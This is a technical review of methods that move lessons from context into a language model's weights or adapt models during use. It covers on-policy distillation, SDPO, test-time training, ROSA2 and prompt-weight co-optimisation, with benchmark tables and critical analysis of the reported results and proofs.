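On-policy training also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, was 67.3% before training on Frozen Lake, 67.1% after on-policy training, and 65.1% after training on the teacher's text.

The advantage may not extend to long tasks. Chen (2026) reports in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* that good attempts by the teacher gave agents a much more stable training signal than the agents' own attempts. If an agent deletes the wrong file at its third step, a teacher following that attempt can only suggest the best fourth step, whereas a full attempt by the teacher shows how to avoid the mistake. Attempts in the games that Ye and colleagues used last at most five moves, so an early mistake affects fewer later moves.

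### A loop between deployment and training

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, turn on-policy distillation into a cycle for a model that people are already using:

1. The deployed model works on its tasks, and the operator collects records of its actions and the text that came back.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds new lessons to a list. It does this ten times with different random choices, which produces ten lists.
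3. From a second set of records, the operator takes every point at which the model had to act. The student writes its next reply from that point, and a frozen teacher with one of the ten lists in its context supplies the target probabilities.
4. The updated model replaces the deployed one, and the cycle starts again.

The operator doesn't need access to the user's environment, because the student never has to see what its new reply would have caused. The operator doesn't need rewards either. Dong and colleagues simulated deployment with Frozen Lake and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and withheld the rules of both so the model had to work them out. The table gives the percentage of games won after one cycle, averaged over ten random seeds.

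| Model and game | Source of experience | No experience | In context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Raw records | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Lessons from its own games | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from its own games | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

These results are better evidence that distillation can outperform the context it starts from, because Dong and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance and always used the final weights. Performance improved further with more cycles. The lessons eventually stopped helping as the list grew, but once they had been transferred to the weights, the model could start a new list from a higher level of performance. By the third cycle, Qwen3-1.7B's replies on Frozen Lake had also shrunk to about 70% of their original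 length.

Frozen Lake is a weak test of generalisation, though. The grid has nine squares, and in the original game the start and goal are in opposite corners. That leaves only 21 ways to place the two holes, so nearly every test map must also have appeared in training. Sokoban's six-by-six grid allows far more maps, and the gain over the context was smaller there.

Lessons from a larger model helped Qwen3-1.7B less than its own lessons did. Ye and colleagues found that smaller models could even get worse at mathematics when lessons written by Qwen3-8B were added to their contexts. But when Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher and read the lessons itself, a smaller model trained on its predictions improved. Training can therefore pass on advice that a small model can't use by reading it.

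### Feedback on a single attempt

The teacher's extra context can also be feedback on what the student has just done, as in SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used in place of GRPO. In SDPO, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task several times, and a program checks each attempt. A copy of the model then acts as the teacher. Its prompt contains the task and a successful attempt from the same group or, if there is none, the error output of the failed attempt. The teacher computes its own probability for each possible next token at every point in the student's original attempt, without writing a new answer. A gradient step then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

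In one of their examples, the model has to return all numbers from 1 to n and writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback tells it not to include n. Suppose that after the letter n the student expects a plus sign with probability 0.9 and a closing bracket with probability 0.05, and that the feedback reverses these for the teacher. In SDPO the advantage of a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

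- plus sign: ln(0.05/0.9) = −2.9
- closing bracket: ln(0.9/0.05) = +2.9
- the word "list", on which both agree: ln 1 = 0

The update thus targets only the faulty part of the line, whereas GRPO would give every token of the attempt the same advantage.

SDPO takes little more time than GRPO, since reading an attempt is much faster than writing one. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The model practised on the same problems it was tested on, with half of the test cases visible, so the result measures progress on known problems. On science questions and tool use, with separate test questions, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The only feedback in those tasks was a successful attempt from the group, if there was one. GRPO did better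 on biology with both models tested. All of these results come from ordinary training.

### Why the teacher has to be good at using context

The teacher differs from the student only in what its context contains. If the model can't interpret an error message, its predictions are the same with and without the message, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. If the model misinterprets the message, the student learns the same mistake.

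SDPO's lead over GRPO accordingly grew with model size. It was small for Qwen3-0.6B and much larger for Qwen3-8B. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt the larger models. Hübotter and colleagues didn't test models above 8 billion weights, so their results don't show whether the lead keeps growing.

Accuracy also depends on what the feedback contains. In shorter runs on LiveCodeBench, it reached 39.9% when the teacher's prompt could include only error output, 42.6% when it could include only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it could include either. Adding the student's failed attempt to the prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher's predictions then tended to match the attempt.

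The student can become more accurate than its teacher. Before training, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems when it wrote answers itself, and a student that learned from a frozen copy of it reached 48.8%. The teacher reads the feedback on one attempt at a time, while training updates the student's weights with corrections from thousands of attempts.

Training can become unstable when the teacher changes together with the student. SDPO reached 36.1% when the current model was its own teacher, and training eventually broke down. It reached 49.3% when the teacher followed the student slowly. Ye and colleagues saw the same problem on Sokoban, where accuracy was 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with one that changed at every step. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a related method that also keeps the initial model as the teacher and shows that teacher a reference answer.

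### Distillation during a task

SDPO can also work on a single problem at test time. Hübotter and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. On nine of them, 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct solution. They compared three ways of using up to 2,750 attempts: sampling independently, keeping feedback from earlier attempts in the context, and training with SDPO after every 16 attempts to move that feedback into the weights.

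| Problems | Independent attempts | Feedback in context | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 very hard | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |
| 19 hard | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |

The figures are the chance of finding at least one solution. SDPO also needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance on the very hard problems. Until the first success, GRPO would have been no better than independent sampling, because every reward is zero. After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one problem that no other method solved.

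Accumulated feedback did worse than no feedback at all, which suggests that the model couldn't make good use of such a long list. The context filled up only after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts. On 78% of the problems, the initial teacher solved nothing when it answered after one round of feedback, yet its token-by-token corrections still led to a solution in some cases. The sample is small, and the comparison counts only attempts, not the compute used by SDPO's gradient steps. It also excludes problems that none of the three methods solved.

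Agents can do something similar partway through a longer task. *ReTTT* (2026) describes an agent that regularly stops to write down procedures it has learned, keeps them in a small memory, and trains temporary weights on them and some older procedures. The updated model then acts and writes the next procedures, while the original weights stay frozen. This agent completed more tasks than aTTT, an earlier test-time training method, on three benchmarks and with two model families. *ReTTT* argues that an agent's raw history is poor training material, which agrees with the Sokoban result. ASCENT (October 2026), cited by Mirtaheri and colleagues, also trains long-running agents during use, by self-distilling experience that has passed a check.

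### Weights that change as the model reads

Some models train on the text itself while reading it, without a teacher. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, TTT-E2E, built on a Transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one gradient step to reduce its error in predicting them. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore leads to 128 updates, and the updated weights can carry information from text that has left the attention window. The window has to be at least as long as each 1,000-token batch, so that attention covers the text the weights have not yet been trained on.

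This is dynamic evaluation with one major addition. An ordinary model trains to predict well with fixed weights, although dynamic evaluation will change them later. TTT-E2E trains for the situation it will meet. Let W₀ be its weights before it reads a text and ℓ_i the loss on batch i. The updates are

W_i = W_{i−1} − η∇ℓ_i(W_{i−1})

and training looks for the W₀ that minimises the average of ℓ_i(W_{i−1}). Each batch thus counts with the weights as they stand after all earlier updates, and training has to differentiate through the gradient steps themselves. In a toy version with no attention at all, updates starting from ordinary weights barely helped, while updates starting from weights prepared in this way predicted almost as well as full attention.

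The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Its loss stayed below that of a Transformer with full attention as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast on an H100. The computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, because attention is limited to its window. At 760 million weights, the method lowered the loss from 2.827 with the window alone to 2.805, which reduces perplexity by about 2%. To protect older knowledge, the method updates only feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed.

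TTT-E2E needs this special training from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead adapt an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a comparatively cheap round of further training, after which it did better on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They leave its attention layers as they are and change only the last matrix W of the feed-forward layers. For each token in a chunk, the update is

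W ← W + η · v · zᵀ

where z is the vector that enters the matrix at that token and v is a target made from the tokens that follow. If a similar vector z′ comes up later, the change adds η(z · z′)v to the output and so makes the same continuation more probable. Suppose that the code "vrf" has z = (1, 0) and that "verified" comes next. When "vrf" returns, the output moves towards "verified" by the full ηv. A token with the vector (0, 1) is unaffected. Earlier methods typically used the current token as the target, which stores the text but doesn't help to predict what comes next. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

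### What gets lost on the way

The same formula also explains why exact detail gets lost. The output for a token with the vector (0.6, 0.8) moves towards "verified" by 0.6ηv, whether or not that word belongs there. The number of vectors that can avoid such overlap is limited to the number of dimensions in the space, and a long text has many more tokens than that. Attention, by contrast, keeps a separate key and value for every token. Tandon and colleagues accept this weakness and compare their model to a person who remembers what a lecture taught but not its first word. A low average loss can hide the weakness, because one account number makes up a tiny share of a long document. Saka's gradient steps improved prediction but recovered none of the answers lost when he cut the document.

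Distilling notes into the weights loses detail for a different reason. The student learns only the parts of the notes that change the teacher's predictions on the practice inputs, so it doesn't learn an exception that none of those inputs involve.

Correcting a lesson is also harder in the weights than in a prompt. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do one of four tasks depending on a number in its prompt, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. In a prompt, the same correction would have meant editing four lines. The retrained model did the right task for the new number with 68% accuracy, but it still scored 61% on that task when the prompt contained the wrong number, because it had learned to recognise the task from the kind of input and mostly ignored the number. Mixing all kinds of input in the practice set cut the score with the wrong number to 16%, while accuracy with the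 right number was 70%.

The source of a lesson disappears as well. The teacher in the price example can see who wrote the note about cents and when, and can give it less weight if a newer note contradicts it. The student assigns query A a probability of 0.9 whether the rule came from the database's administrator, a guess by the model or a malicious user. An operator who keeps the notes can still trace the rule. *ENGRAM* (2026), which trains an agent's verified experience into an adapter, separately tests before release whether the agent can now do without its stored guidance. If training fails, the records stay as they were.

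## Refining the request and the weights within one conversation

Context distillation moves lessons into the weights so that the model can later work without the text. ROSA2, which *Words & Weights* introduced at the ICML conference in 2026, uses changes to both the text and the weights throughout a conversation. Each time the user rejects an answer, ROSA2 rewrites the feedback as a clearer instruction and updates the weights, and the model uses both to produce its next answer. The weight update is ROSA, an earlier method from largely the same group that takes a single step away from the rejected answer.

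### Why a turn fails

A rejection doesn't show why the answer was unacceptable. Suppose a shop manager asks for the average order value by region and rejects the model's database query. The manager may have wanted refunds left out, in which case the request was unclear and one more sentence would fix it. Or the request may have been clear, but the model can't correctly join the two tables the query needs, in which case rewording the request would help little.

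*Words & Weights* starts from this uncertainty and argues that neither kind of adaptation is enough on its own. A model with frozen weights may be unable to do a task even when better prompts make the task clear, and updating the weights without clarifying the request trains the model on complaints it has misinterpreted.

A simple formula makes the argument testable. Let u be the chance that the model understands the request, and a the chance that it succeeds once it has understood. Its overall chance of success is u · a. If both are 0.5, it solves 25% of its tasks. Raising either one to 0.9 gives 45%, and raising both gives 81%. The interaction term is 81 − 45 − 45 + 25 = +16 points. In general, it equals the improvement in u times the improvement in a, so it is positive whenever both improve. But if the two changes fix the same failures, for instance if a hint in the prompt and a weight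 update both stop the model from repeating a mistake, the gains overlap and the interaction term is negative.

*Words & Weights* also examines the diagnosis with an experiment that switches method at turn 5. The first method has already failed five times on any problem still unsolved, so new successes after the switch would mean that the two methods solve partly different problems. They wouldn't show why the first method failed, because almost any change might help a model that is stuck. A useful control would be to switch to a second method of the same type, such as another way of rewriting the prompt.

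Some turns fail even though the model understands the request and can do the task. In a case study by Wei and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Its first answer gave the right coordinates, (3, π/2), but not in the box the grader checks, so the grader's feedback was that the answer was wrong. Without weight updates, the model reworked the problem and concluded that it had been right. With ROSA, it added a section headed "Final Answer" on the third turn.

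### One turn of ROSA2

A conversation lasts at most ten turns. The model starts with its original weights and an adapter set to zero, and each turn has the same steps:

1. The model answers, using the conversation so far and the current adapter.
2. The user, or a program standing in for the user, accepts or rejects the answer. Acceptance ends the conversation.
3. After a rejection, TextGrad rewrites the user's reply. The model itself acts as the critic, reads the failed answer and turns the reply into a more precise instruction.
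4. ROSA makes one update to the adapter, which lowers the probability of the rejected answer.
5. The failed answer and the rewritten reply join the conversation, and the model tries again with the new adapter.

The adapter has rank 1, and TextGrad makes one edit per turn. No stronger model acts as the critic, so the gains can't come from a larger model's knowledge, though they might have in the original tests of TextGrad.

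*Words & Weights* gives two examples of the rewriting. One user complains, "No, the tone is off and the answer still feels wrong." The rewritten version is a request for a shorter answer in a neutral tone, with an instruction to check the factual claim again. Another user writes, "This is not what I meant; make it more practical." The rewritten version is a request for concrete steps and fewer general claims. Both rewrites involve some guessing. For example, the first user never said the answer was too long.

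Steps 3 and 4 run in parallel, which saves time but delays the benefit of the rewriting. In the algorithm, the weight update uses an answer that the model wrote before the latest clarification, so the first update in every conversation uses an answer to the original request. The plain-language summary of *Words & Weights* instead describes the clarified instruction as the basis for the update.

After the complaint about tone, ROSA still makes a correct but brusque answer less probable. The rewritten instruction may compensate on the next turn by steering the model towards a politer version of the same answer. If the user rejects that too, the next update will at least be based on an answer to a clearer request.

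### The main results

The main experiments use problems with known solutions. A program accepts or rejects each answer by comparing it with the solution or, if the answer is code, by running tests on it. Accuracy is the percentage of problems that the model solves within ten turns. The baseline also gets ten turns, but the reply after every failure is the same and tells the model that its answer is wrong and to try another way of thinking. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. "Prompt" means TextGrad alone, and "Weights" means ROSA alone. The last two columns are calculated from the four scores.

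| Benchmark | Neither | Prompt | Weights | Both | Lead over the better single method | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 17.4 | +5.2 |
| MATH-500 | 42.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 80.6 | 18.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.0 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 84.4 | 8.6 | −5.0 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 24.2 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 12.4 | −2.0 |
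| MT-AIME24 (hard mathematics in many languages) | 29.4 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 4.4 | −4.8 |
| MT-MATH100 (easier mathematics in many languages) | 75.2 | 81.2 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 78.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 4.7 | +0.4 |

*Words & Weights* ran the same seven benchmarks on four other models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. ROSA2 had the highest score in all 35 comparisons, with a median lead of 5.5 points over the better single method. Some leads were negligible. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.8% on MT-AIME24 with both changes and 37.6% with the prompt alone. On HumanEval, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.2% with both and 39.3% with weights alone. The table may contain a copying error, since two different models have identical SuperGPQA scores under all four methods.

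The headline gains are much larger because they compare ROSA2 with the unadapted model. For Qwen3-8B, they are 30.8 points on MATH and 37.8 on MATH-500. Adding weight updates to feedback rewriting gains 17.4 and 18.2 points, and adding feedback rewriting to weight updates gains 18.6 and 19.8 points.

### Do the two changes reinforce each other?

*Words & Weights* calls the two changes synergistic and "not merely additive". Qwen3-8B's results on MATH fit this description. The formula u · a predicts a combined score of 78.9% (63.4 × 62.2 / 50.0), close to the actual 80.8%.

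Most of the other results don't fit. The interaction term is positive in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, above +5 points in three and below −5 in twelve. Qwen3-0.6B's score on MATH rose from 19.6% to 65.0% with prompt adaptation alone, 66.2% with weight adaptation alone, and 70.8% with both, an interaction of −40.8 points. The interaction is still strongly negative in log-odds. The two methods must have fixed largely the same failures in this model, so adding the second helped little.

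Even the positive result for Qwen3-8B depends on the prompt method in the comparison. A second experiment on MATH includes a stronger TextGrad prompt and a different kind of self-critique:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning before the test | 64.4 | 1.2 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 67.8 | 16.0 |
| Self-critique | 70.8 | 2.1 |
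| TextGrad with the stronger prompt | 71.4 | 2.2 |
| ROSA2 with TextGrad | 80.8 | 4.1 |
| ROSA2 with self-critique | 81.6 | 4.1 |

Replacing 63.4 with 71.4 cuts ROSA2's lead from 17.4 to 9.4 points and changes the interaction term from +5.2 to −2.8. This may be unfair to ROSA2, whose score of 80.8 comes from the main table and probably used the weaker prompt. Self-critique allows a cleaner comparison, since one row uses it alone and another combines it with ROSA. There, ROSA2 leads by 10.8 points and the interaction is −1.4. In log-odds, both interactions are close to zero (+0.02 and +0.11), so the two gains roughly add on that scale.

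Random variation adds to the doubt. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for the baseline, 1.7 for TextGrad, 0.9 for ROSA and 0.3 for ROSA2. If the runs are independent, the interaction of +5.2 has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Combining the two methods clearly helps Qwen3-8B on MATH, because a lead of 9 or 10 points is much larger than this noise, but it remains uncertain whether they reinforce each other.

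ROSA2's accuracy levels off on MT-AIME24 when a problem needs mathematical concepts that the model knows poorly in the language of the question. On BigCodeBench-Hard's programming tasks, late failures often involve unfamiliar library functions. *Words & Weights* concludes that ROSA2 draws out latent abilities and can't replace looking up missing knowledge. This weakens the diagnosis, which assumes that the weight update supplies what a prompt can't. If the ability is already latent in the weights, a better prompt might draw it out too.

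### Ten attempts and an answer key

The accept-or-reject signal comes from an answer key, and the model can keep trying until it is right. Even a model that never learned anything would solve more problems in ten attempts than in one. Qwen3-8B solved only 15.8% of the MATH problems on the first turn. If every problem had the same 15.8% chance on every attempt, ten independent attempts would solve

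1 − (1 − 0.158)¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of them, slightly more than ROSA2. The real figure would be lower, because some problems are much harder than others. But the comparison needs this control, ten fresh attempts with the same answer key, and the majority vote over 16 answers doesn't provide it, since a vote can't use the key. In earlier tests by Wei and colleagues with Qwen3-0.6B, picking the best of ten samples gave 36.4% on MATH, compared with 50.2% for ROSA. Extra attempts therefore probably don't explain the whole gain.

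ROSA2's low starting point is another reason for caution. In their work on TTRL, Zuo and colleagues measured 82.3% on MATH-500 for single answers from the unadapted Qwen3-8B. ROSA2 brought the same model to 80.6% with up to ten graded turns. *Words & Weights* attributes its low baseline to a plain prompt, meant to resemble a naive user's, and notes that official scores often rely on worked examples or voting. Zuo and colleagues, however, did not use voting for their score. Part of ROSA2's gain may therefore come from getting the model to finish its answers and put them in the required box.

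The two papers also report different scores. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Wei and colleagues reported 58.8% for the baseline and 72.8% for ROSA, while the later paper reports 42.8% and 60.8%. Measured against 72.8%, ROSA2's lead on this benchmark would shrink from 18.2 points to 7.8. For Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, ROSA's score is instead higher in the later paper, at 66.2% compared with 50.2% in the earlier one.

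ROSA2 also took fewer turns on MATH, averaging 4.4 compared with 7.2 for the baseline, 6.0 for TextGrad and 6.3 for ROSA. The reported 40% reduction is again relative to the baseline. These averages must count each unsolved problem as ten turns. The baseline solved 15.8% of the problems on the first turn and 34.2% later, so an average of 7.2 over solved problems alone would require the later ones to average more than ten turns. Much of the reduction therefore comes from ROSA2 solving more problems. Among solved problems alone, the averages are about 4.4 turns for the baseline and 3.1 for ROSA2.

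*Words & Weights* also compares ROSA2 with SDPO, in which the model learns from the predictions it makes after reading feedback. SDPO reached only 53.6% on MATH when it adapted during the conversation, and 69.0% when the model had first trained with it on other MATH problems. The test conditions suited SDPO poorly. Hübotter and colleagues updated the model after every 16 attempts at a hard problem, but in this comparison the model gave only one answer per turn. If the feedback was the standard reply that the answer is wrong, it also contained almost no information that could improve the model's predictions.

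### Agents that operate a screen

The strongest evidence that the two changes reinforce each other comes from agents that perform tasks on a computer (OSWorld) or a phone (AndroidWorld). *Words & Weights* tested two versions of UI-TARS-7B, a model built for such tasks. In the earlier tests of ROSA, an agent took about 15 actions before it learned whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, ROSA then made one update on the whole sequence. ROSA2 also has the model review the failed actions and write instructions for the next attempt. The table gives success rates in percent.

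| Model and benchmark | Neither | Prompt | Weights | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, OSWorld | 13.2 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 23.6 | +5.3 |
| First version, AndroidWorld | 27.6 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 35.3 | +3.7 |
| Second version, OSWorld | 14.8 | 14.9 | 18.0 | 24.4 | +6.3 |
| Second version, AndroidWorld | 28.9 | 28.7 | 31.7 | 36.6 | +5.1 |

Rewriting the prompt alone barely changed the scores, but it added 4 to 6 points when the weights changed too. According to *Words & Weights*, the written analysis turns one late failure signal into detailed guidance, which the weight update can then use. The scores also fit a second explanation, that the weight update could make the prompt more effective. An agent that strongly favours one sequence of clicks may ignore written advice until an update has made that sequence less likely.

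The random error in these results is unknown, because the five repeated runs covered only Qwen3-8B on MATH. After rounding, the scores for updating the weights alone match those that Wei and colleagues had reported for ROSA with a language model supplying the reward. If ROSA2 used a different reward, or if the scores come from separate runs, some of the difference may be due to the setup.

### Vague and mistaken feedback

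Protection against noisy feedback is a main argument for ROSA2, but no experiment varies the amount of noise. A competition problem is already a clear request, and the simulated user gives the same reply to every wrong answer. Since the user's intention needs little clarifying in these tests, TextGrad probably helps by suggesting where the reasoning went wrong.

The closest test to an ordinary conversation uses MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-5.2 as both the user and the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted an answer after an average of 2.1 turns with ROSA2, which makes both changes, compared with 3.5 for TextGrad, 3.8 for ROSA and 4.8 for ordinary prompting. ROSA2's final answers beat the model's one-turn answers 85.4% of the time, compared with 71.5%, 75.5% and 62.3% respectively for the other methods. Its gain over ordinary prompting was only 0.7 points more than the separate gains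 from TextGrad and ROSA added together. Because GPT-5.2 filled both roles, the test measures how well ROSA2 satisfies GPT-5.2, which may give clearer feedback than a person would.

A direct test would vary the noise in the simulated user's feedback. The user could reject a known share of correct answers, or replace a known share of precise complaints with vague ones. Running all four methods at each noise level would show whether ROSA degrades faster than ROSA2. If rewriting protects the weight update, ROSA2's lead over ROSA should grow as the share of vague complaints rises. Rewriting may protect less against false rejections, because TextGrad would turn a mistaken complaint into a clear but mistaken instruction.

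### Time and memory

The two reports of ROSA2's running time on MATH disagree. It takes about 4.1 times as long as the baseline in the comparison with self-critique, but less time than the baseline in a separate table (297.6 seconds per problem, compared with 334.5). The first comparison lists a vote over 16 answers at 16 times the baseline, which suggests that the baseline is the time taken to generate one answer. But the 50.0% accuracy listed beside that baseline is the score after up to ten turns, which would take far longer than one answer.

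The times per turn explain the second result. On one H20 graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took 46.4 seconds per turn without adaptation. With ROSA2, it took 37.6 seconds to write a shorter answer and about 30 seconds for the two updates in parallel, or 67.2 seconds in total. Multiplying by the average number of turns gives

- baseline: 46.4 × 7.2 ≈ 334 seconds
- ROSA2: 67.2 × 4.4 ≈ 296 seconds

The 11% saving depends on running the updates at the same time. If they ran one after the other, a turn would take about 97 seconds and a problem about 428. The user also has to wait about 30 seconds after each rejection before the next answer starts, because neither update can begin until the rejection arrives. Memory is a smaller concern, with a peak of 93.7 gigabytes compared with 90.6.

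The cost table has no entry for TextGrad or ROSA alone, and the comparison could change if each method had equal time. By the first set of times, TextGrad takes about half as long as ROSA2, so it could have run nearly twice as many turns in the same time. When Wei and colleagues doubled ROSA's limit to twenty turns, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on MATH rose by 14.6 points.

### The mathematical argument

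The argument for changing both context and weights begins with the total differential. If the loss L depends on the request x and the weights θ, small changes in both alter it by about

dL = (∂L/∂x) · dx + (∂L/∂θ) · dθ

This holds for any smooth function, so it shows that both variables can affect the loss but not that both have to change. Suppose L = (x + θ − 1)², with x and θ starting at 0. Both derivatives are −2, yet raising either variable to 1 with the other left at 0 brings the loss to zero. Whether one variable is enough depends on how far it can move and which errors it can correct, and the differential doesn't specify either. The formula also treats the request as a point in a continuous space, whereas TextGrad replaces one text with another.

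The first theorem states that a clearer request makes the required weight update smaller. Let R(x) be the gap between the current and target probabilities, and J the matrix of derivatives that relates changes in the weights to changes in those probabilities. The proof uses the bound

‖Δθ(x)‖ ≤ ‖R(x)‖ / σ_min(J)

where σ_min(J), the smallest singular value, measures how little the probabilities may respond to a change in the weights. The proof argues that a clearer request reduces R, which lowers the bound, and concludes that the update shrinks as well. That doesn't follow. If one person has at most $10 and another has at most $6, the second may still have more money.

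The derivatives also change with the request. With one weight, the update is the gap R divided by the derivative J. Suppose the original request gives R = 0.2 and J = 0.5, so the update is 0.4. If the clearer request gives R = 0.1 and J = 0.1, the gap is half as large but the update is 1.0. Wei and colleagues warn that a small change in the target need not mean a small change in the weights.

For long answers, the size of the gap hardly matters at all, because the tiny probability p of the rejected answer cancels out of ROSA's update. With β = 1, the size of the update is about

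0.63 / ‖∇ log p‖

A clearer request can increase or decrease the size of this gradient, and therefore the size of the update. The proof also assumes that ROSA's target comes from the user's ideal answers, but ROSA builds it from the model's current probabilities and one rejection.

The second theorem bounds the distance between the model and the user's preferences after T turns. The bound is the initial distance, minus an improvement for each turn, plus a penalty that grows with the squared sizes of the changes to the request and the weights. The improvement on each turn is proportional to the probability that the model gave to its rejected answer. A clearer request should make that answer less probable and so reduce the guaranteed improvement, although *Words & Weights* argues that it increases the improvement by making good answers more probable. If the rejected answer is long, its probability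 is close to zero anyway. Unless the penalty is equally small, the bound allows the model to end up further from the user's preferences than it started.

Measurements support the idea of smaller updates better than the proof does. On MATH with Qwen3-8B, the size of ROSA2's weight update fell from 0.0352 on the first turn to 0.0114 on the fifth and 0.0021 on the tenth. Its updates also became smaller than those of ROSA alone when both methods started from the same adapter. Clearer requests may be the reason, but the conversations also differ because each method produces its own answers and leaves different problems unsolved. To isolate the effect of clearer requests, one could compute ROSA's update twice from the same failed answer and weights, once with the original request and once with the rewritten one.

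## Optimising prompts and weights in turn on a training set

ROSA2 adapts a model while a user waits for the next answer. Most methods that change both prompts and weights instead learn from a training set with known answers, over hours or days, before anyone uses the model. They are only indirectly relevant to test-time adaptation, because they show how prompt and weight changes affect each other when examples and reliable scores are plentiful, which is rare after deployment. Context Tuning is the exception, because it needs only a few solved examples of the task at hand.

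### Prompts, then weights, then prompts again

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, introduced an early method of this kind, BetterTogether. It is meant for programs that call a language model several times. Their program for HotpotQA, for example, makes two calls to write search queries and a third to answer the question. The training set contains the final answers but no correct search queries, so the method has to produce its own training data:

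1. Run the program on training questions and keep the runs that end in a correct answer. Try different handfuls of these runs as worked examples in the prompts, and keep the handful that scores best on validation questions.
2. Run the program with the new prompts and again keep the successful runs. Put the plain original prompts back into these runs, then train a LoRA adapter on them.
3. Repeat the first step with the new weights.

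Better prompts in the first step give the second step more successful runs to train on. The second step trains with the original plain prompts, so it is also a form of context distillation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | Neither | Prompts | Weights | Prompts twice | Prompts, weights, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
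| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 77.0 |

Soylu and colleagues also tested shorter sequences and a third task, classifying iris flowers. Some combination of prompt and weight optimisation scored best in seven of the nine cases, but no single order was consistently best, and picking the best of three orders after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favour of combining them. In the table, the full sequence beats optimising the prompts twice by only 1.0 point on average, and it falls 0.2 points behind when the iris task is included. Soylu and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why both steps matter.

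*ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeated part of this test on GSM8K with the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three prompt optimisers. Training the weights before optimising the prompts changed accuracy by +1.6, −1.8 and +0.1 points compared with optimising the prompts alone. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the weight training added little or nothing.

*Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate optimisers with a single network, MetaTuner. The network reads a question, then one branch writes a prompt for it and another produces a LoRA adapter for it. With Qwen2.5-7B, MetaTuner scored 48.7% on MATH and 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 41.6% and 67.9% for BetterTogether. In the same comparison, BetterTogether did worse than the best single method on both benchmarks (43.8% for a form of fine-tuning on MATH,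 75.1% for a prompt optimiser on GSM8K). Leaving either branch out of MetaTuner's joint training lowered the score by only about 1 point on average. But the prompt writer and the answering model had both already been fine-tuned separately, so this doesn't measure the full contribution of either branch.

### Tuning the stored examples

In ordinary in-context learning, a model computes and stores key and value vectors for the solved examples, then uses them without changing them. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) improves these vectors with gradient steps while keeping the model's weights frozen.

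Suppose the task has solved examples A, B and C. To train on C, the method hides C's stored vectors, measures how well the model predicts C's answer from the vectors for A and B, and adjusts the vectors for A and B to lower the loss. It does the same for A and B in turn. Akyürek and colleagues used this leave-one-out idea for test-time training of the weights, and here it is applied to the context. Training the context takes less time. When the weights change, the model has to reread all the other examples for each prediction, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. With frozen weights, the model can reuse the stored vectors, so the work grows linearly.

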